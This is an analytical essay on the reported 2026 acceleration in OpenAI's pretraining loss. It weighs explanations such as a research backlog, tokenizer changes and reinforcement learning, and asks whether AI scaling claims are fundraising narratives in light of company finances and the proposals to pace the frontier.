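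METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, leaving out a further internal model. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

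The ratio is large partly because the earlier line is nearly flat. Over the three to four years before the break, 0.022 a year adds up to 0.07 or 0.08, roughly the size of the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI took that step within about a year, so its pace then was at least half the 2026 pace and possibly faster. The flat period between the two may therefore be the unusual one.

### Why did the loss fall faster?

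The usual scaling laws suggest the opposite. If compute grows fourfold a year and loss falls with the 2020 exponent of 0.05, each year removes about 7% of the remaining loss. A loss of 0.90 becomes 0.84, then 0.78, then 0.73, and the yearly steps shrink from 0.060 to 0.056 to 0.052. With a constant term like the one in the 2022 formula, they shrink faster still. These numbers are illustrative, not fitted to OpenAI's data, but the yearly steps shrink under any power law with steady growth in compute.

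On the same assumptions, a one-year fall of 0.156 from 0.90 would take about 45 times as much compute, or an equivalent gain from better methods. A fall of 0.022 would take 1.6 times as much. Some change moved OpenAI from well below the expected pace to well above it.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra or a sibling model, and that this was enough time for another large training run on chips OpenAI had not yet fully used. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" but does not claim to know that it is true.

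gw's explanation could plausibly account for the factor of 45. If better methods are worth a factor of four a year, as Amodei guessed, a two-year backlog would supply a factor of 16, and tripling the compute would cover the rest. The timing fits less well, because the fall began with GPT-5.3, about a month before Spud. If gw is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up its stored ideas and spare chips, whereas a lasting change in the pace of research would keep it going.

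Better algorithms are therefore part of gw's account, but they could also be a separate explanation if OpenAI's researchers made unusually large discoveries in 2026. The chart can't show whether a gain came from a new idea or from an old one finally put to use.

AI may also have helped to find the improvements. OpenAI's models were producing new mathematics in 2026, so they were probably of some use in the company's own research. However, Pachocki wrote that a similar avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, which suggests he did not think AI had already caused most of the 2026 fall in loss. AI assistance probably contributed something, but the loss data don't show how much.

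The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who relays this, doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Since every model was tested on the same code, comparisons between models are more reliable than any single figure. A bigger problem is that the sample contains only code. A company that raised the share of code in its training data would lower its loss on code by more than its loss on other text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives that share as an example of the unglamorous choices behind pretraining gains.

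The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, could distort the early part of the curve. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change. If the old tokenizer splits a file into 300 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, the total loss is 270. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 270 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.00 per token. The switch could therefore have hidden a real improvement in 2024 and made the curve before 2026 look flatter than it was. It cannot explain the fall from GPT-5.3 onwards unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

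Anthropic's data are more useful here than any of these arguments. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says he was responding in kind to Pachocki. According to METR's reading of the curve, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels aren't comparable, but the shapes of the curves suggest that the flat stretch was largely OpenAI's own problem, as gw supposed. If the world's supply of useful text had run out in 2024, Anthropic's progress should have stalled too. The modest acceleration at both companies could also have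 a shared cause, such as better methods or help from AI.

None of this confirms or refutes a scaling law, because OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis. The steep fall matches the 2020 exponent if the company used 45 times as much effective compute in a year, but the formula failed badly if compute and methods stayed the same. Raschka thinks the chart settles the question of a plateau but would still like to see it redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis.

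### How much came from reinforcement learning

Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's models became much more capable while their pretraining loss barely changed. GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example, because their losses were similar. On a capability index that combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scores about 127, and Epoch AI puts o3 at 147. That 20-point gap is more than twice the gap between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026). Since pretraining differed so little, most of the gain must have come from later stages of training, chiefly RL, and from the extra inference compute o3 uses to reason at length.

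Kaplan reports the same thing from inside Anthropic, where large-scale RL produced big gains on the index but almost no change in loss. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the rate of improvement on the index roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and for Anthropic only in late 2025. Others credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the RL speed-up later than OpenAI did, since each company sped up once and by about the same amount.

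In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss fell sharply, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching break. Techkoll summarizes a possible explanation that three METR researchers offered on 5 December. Models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers, and improving that ability can raise benchmark scores without lowering loss. OpenAI may have relied more on that ability in some years and more on pretraining in others, so that overall performance rose fairly evenly. This is a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note, but it would explain both periods.

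### Was Sutskever right?

The answer depends on how one reads Sutskever's qualifier "as we know it." If it refers to a period when companies made most of their progress by training larger models on more human text, then he was right about OpenAI, and he said it early. He gave the talk just as reasoning models were becoming dominant, and two of his three candidates for what would come next, agents and inference compute, became central to the industry within a year.

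It is harder to tell whether his reason was right. He said that pretraining would change because data had stopped growing, and the companies have not published what their 2026 models were trained on. If OpenAI lowered its loss with large amounts of synthetic text, pretraining changed largely for the reason he gave. If it did so by finally training bigger models properly on ordinary text, the limit he described did not yet apply. His prediction was vague enough to be true in either case, so saying "unquestionably" was less bold than it sounds.

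The gains from pretraining did not end, though most people took Sutskever to be making the simpler claim that they had. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen further since GPT-5.2 than it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sutskever's remark to Reuters about a plateau encouraged the mistake. The remark described OpenAI's main line of models fairly well at the time, but GPT-4.5 was an exception when it came out three months later, and the loss of Anthropic's models had never stopped falling.

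## Are these claims fundraising narratives?

Frontier models cost so much to train that their makers depend on outside money, and the claim that progress follows a law gives investors a reason to provide it. Some critics say that AI company leaders tailor their forecasts to their companies' financial needs. Others say only that investors have bet too much on an unproven idea, which could be true even if everyone who promoted it was sincere.

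Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of deep learning, makes the milder complaint. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, wrote that investors had spent about half a trillion dollars on the premise that more data and chips would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. He said the scaling laws were observations that might not last, unlike gravity, and quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, making the same point. He expected many AI companies never to recover their investment. Part of his technical case has held up poorly, because pretraining loss began to fall quickly again and reasoning models achieved far more than he expected. He also noted that companies were demonstrating those models mostly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy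 to check. That point has held up better, since Amodei's main technical doubt a year later was still about tasks without checkable answers.

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor make the fundraising charge most clearly in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, a December 2024 essay. They write that industry leaders have an incentive to say what suits their commercial interests, "and have a track record of doing so". Their example is Sutskever, who had reason to talk up scaling at OpenAI because the company needed to raise money. Later, at Safe Superintelligence, which has much less capital than its rivals, it suited him to tell investors that scale no longer determined which company would succeed. They were also struck by how fast the industry changed its story. Insiders had promised several more years of gains from larger models, but within about a month of three news reports about disappointing results,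 many were recommending inference compute instead.

Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Some people took the gap as a sign that AI companies' leaders had oversold their businesses. If they had, that would be a reason to distrust a company's sales figures, but it would not directly show whether more compute improves a model.

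### What a financial interest proves

When a speaker benefits from being believed, their statement is weaker evidence, but it may still be true. Suppose a chief executive would announce that scaling is continuing 95% of the time when it is, and 80% of the time when it isn't. A listener who started at even odds should then believe there is only about a 54% chance that scaling is continuing. Published measurements, or what companies do with their own money, would be better evidence.

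People who say scaling has stalled can also stand to gain from the claim. Commenting on Sutskever's Reuters interview, The Obsolete Newsletter pointed out that a plateau would help his less-funded company. It added that every executive building large models wants investors to believe AGI is near. Sutskever has had both incentives at different times. Critics can find a motive for whichever position he takes, so they cannot tell from his motives which position is right.

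Narayanan and colleagues also argue that insiders know little more than anyone else. They think access to unreleased models gives an advantage of a few months at most, because so many companies are close to the state of the art. They argue that technical expertise is as common in universities as in AI companies, and that business and social factors matter at least as much as technical expertise to a forecast. They cite a decade of overoptimism about self-driving cars.

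OpenAI kept GPT-4.5's improvement in loss private for almost 21 months, so insiders had important evidence that nobody else could see. This weakens Narayanan and colleagues' case on one point. However, they had also warned that it was premature to declare model scaling dead, and they were right without access to that evidence. OpenAI's sole control over when to publish also supports their advice not to defer to insiders.

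### Belief before measurement

Altman has said that OpenAI's founders had a "religious" level of belief that deep learning would keep getting better with scale. According to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie in *AI's Scale* (2026), the founders held this belief when they set up OpenAI in 2015, and in January 2020 its researchers published the data that supported it.

The founders did have some evidence. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest. It ran on two graphics chips in Krizhevsky's bedroom, and its error rate was 40% lower than that of the best conventional rival. Hinton later said that earlier networks had performed poorly mainly because they were too small. This single result was a good reason to investigate a general rule, but not enough evidence to be certain of one.

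Scientists often believe a hypothesis before they can test it, which does no harm if the test could prove them wrong. The 2020 test could have done so, because the curves might have bent somewhere in the range that Kaplan and colleagues covered. They worked for OpenAI, which already held the belief, and that is a reason for caution. But Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked for a competitor, DeepMind, also found steady gains from scale, even as they corrected the earlier estimate of how to balance model size and training data. The timing also counts against the idea that OpenAI invented the belief for investors. It began as a nonprofit and had no financial return to offer until 2019, though it did have donors to persuade.

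The charge that these claims are fundraising narratives is stronger against the parts of the belief that nobody has measured. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from the trend within the range they tested, but the founders believed the improvement would not stop. Altman gave no figures for his later claim about the economic value of intelligence, which also remains a belief.

### How a forecast can pay for itself

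Moore's law shows how a forecast can help make itself true. *Of Silicon Valley, AI, and the Laws of Infinite Growth*, a critical commentary on the technology industry, describes how Intel and other manufacturers planned their research and investment to meet the next doubling. A company that builds chip-making machines has to start work years before its customers need them, so if it expects the doubling on schedule, it designs for that date. Its customers and rivals do the same, because whoever is late loses sales. When the doubling arrives on time, everyone has more reason to plan around the next one. MacKenzie was already calling Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy in the 1990s.

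The commentary treats AI's scaling laws as the successor to Moore's law, and the flow of money is consistent with this view. MacKenzie cites an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. Companies need enormous investment to continue at anything like that pace, and forecasters expect them to get it. Morgan Stanley's researchers estimated that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2028. Citigroup put total AI investment between 2025 and 2030 at $7.8 trillion, more than the United States is likely to spend on defence in those years.

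This money can sustain a trend because investors who expect better models pay for the additional chips needed to produce them. But their confidence doesn't change how much a model improves per unit of compute. A company can also fund research into more efficient methods to get more from each chip, but it can't schedule a discovery the way it schedules a hardware order. Spending doesn't guarantee demand either, as OpenAI learned from GPT-4.5.

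MacKenzie's main point about Altman's formula is that its "one little word" *log* means diminishing returns. He suggests two reasons companies keep spending anyway. They may think AI is a winner-takes-all business, in which even a slightly better model could bring a near-monopoly. They may also hope small improvements will suddenly add up to AGI or something beyond it.

No company has a monopoly so far. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, though Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners more generously. Amodei doesn't expect a monopoly either. He told Patel that a few firms with somewhat different models could all stay profitable, because with so few competitors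 prices don't have to fall to cost. Companies can overspend in pursuit of a monopoly that never comes, so MacKenzie may still be right about their motives.

A self-fulfilling trend can also reverse. MacKenzie thinks a logarithmic curve alone would let an investment bubble deflate slowly, as each model disappointed people a little more than the last. But fear of missing out usually keeps markets inflated until some small event bursts the bubble. He thinks the cheaply trained model from the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly did so in early 2025. If investors lost confidence, compute would grow more slowly and models would improve less each year. Many people would then wrongly conclude that the scaling laws had failed.

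Even with investors' full support, the trend can't continue indefinitely. Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that the figure was growing about threefold a year. At that rate, it would reach around 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Three more years of threefold growth would raise the yearly cost to between $80 trillion and $120 trillion, comparable to the present output of the world economy. Amodei thinks AI might raise economic growth to 10% or 20% a year, which is far too slow to keep up, and he accepts that the size of the economy will eventually limit the growth of compute.

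### How much compute Amodei will buy

In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if he really expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but less sure how soon customers would pay for it. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order compute before it knows what its revenue will be.

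Anthropic began 2026 with annualized revenue of about $10 billion, after three years of roughly tenfold growth. Two more such years would bring revenue to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Amodei could in theory order $1 trillion of compute in anticipation. But he said that if revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing on earth could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the compute bill. He said tenfold growth "can't go on forever" and guessed that it would slow somewhat during 2026.

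Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, according to Dina. Growth of 47% a quarter compounds to 4.7-fold a year. Because the second quarter was so strong, revenue could still grow nearly tenfold in 2026, but at the third-quarter pace it would fall far short of $1 trillion in 2027.

Anthropic's compute orders fit this caution. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's October filing to go public, reports more than $530 billion of compute spending over the next eight to ten years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly over that period, the two figures imply spending of $53 billion to $100 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. Amodei has bet heavily on AI revenue holding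 up or growing moderately, without betting the company on another hundredfold increase.

The purchases fit Amodei's stated view, since he is surer of capabilities than of sales, better than they fit the objection a critic could raise, that he does not trust his own exponential. A pure promoter would also have little reason to volunteer that growth was about to slow. Amodei used MacKenzie's point about logarithms as a reason for restraint. He told Patel that a company raising the share of its compute that goes to research from 50% to 70% would gain only a factor of 1.4, which is worth little when returns are logarithmic, and that it might do better to spend the money on serving customers.

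### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's accounts are a harder test for Altman's argument that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Dina, citing documents seen by *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company's adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some expenses, rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third. Revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $2.50.

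By this measure costs grew 24% in the quarter and revenue grew 49%. If both rates continued, revenue would catch up with costs in about a year. But revenue had grown only 18% in the quarter before, and at that rate it would never catch up with costs growing at 24%. Aggressive price cuts contributed to the third-quarter jump, so it may also be a poor guide to what customers will pay in the long run.

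A company can report large losses even if each of its models makes a profit. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example in which a company spends $1 billion to train a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. That same year the company spends $10 billion to train the next model, so its accounts show a loss of $7 billion.

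On these numbers, the company would break even if the next model cost $3 billion. It can profit while training costs rise only if each model costs less than three times the last or if revenue per model grows faster. Until then, its losses alone can't show whether it is a healthy company or a bubble. Altman's case for continued investment therefore depends on how much revenue future models will earn, which no scaling law predicts.

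### Asking to slow down

Amodei's September 2026 call to slow AI development seems to go against his company's interest. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that companies "must slow the pace" so that work on its risks could keep up. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei also wanted an exemption from US antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate. In his November post on OpenAI's loss data, Pachocki proposed common limits on loss that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

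If these companies depend on investors' faith in rapid progress, it is odd for them to ask for slower progress. A critic could reply in several ways. Warning that a product is advancing dangerously fast also implies that it is powerful, and Amodei acknowledges that people have long accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that would suit it. A limit on the whole industry might protect the companies already leading it. Finally, the offer to slow down is conditional. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He finds that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

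The limit on loss would also leave companies plenty of room to improve their models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the limit but points out that developers could game the measure, continue with later stages of training, and save better methods for when the limit was lifted. Pachocki did not say who would enforce it. So far the companies have given up little by making these proposals, which would be stronger evidence of sincerity if one company had postponed a major training run without waiting for the others.

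Anthropic's filing is evidence against the view that talk of danger is a sales pitch. It is the document in which the company most directly asks the public for money, so if talk of danger attracted investors, the company should have emphasized it there. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic instead played the danger down and tried to sound like a normal business.

Amodei's proposal to admit evaluators is also hard to reconcile with the idea that he is bluffing about progress. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists employee-like access for evaluators among his proposals for legislation. People with that access could discover whether a company's models were improving as fast as its leaders claimed, so an executive who knew that progress had stalled would have good reason to keep them out.
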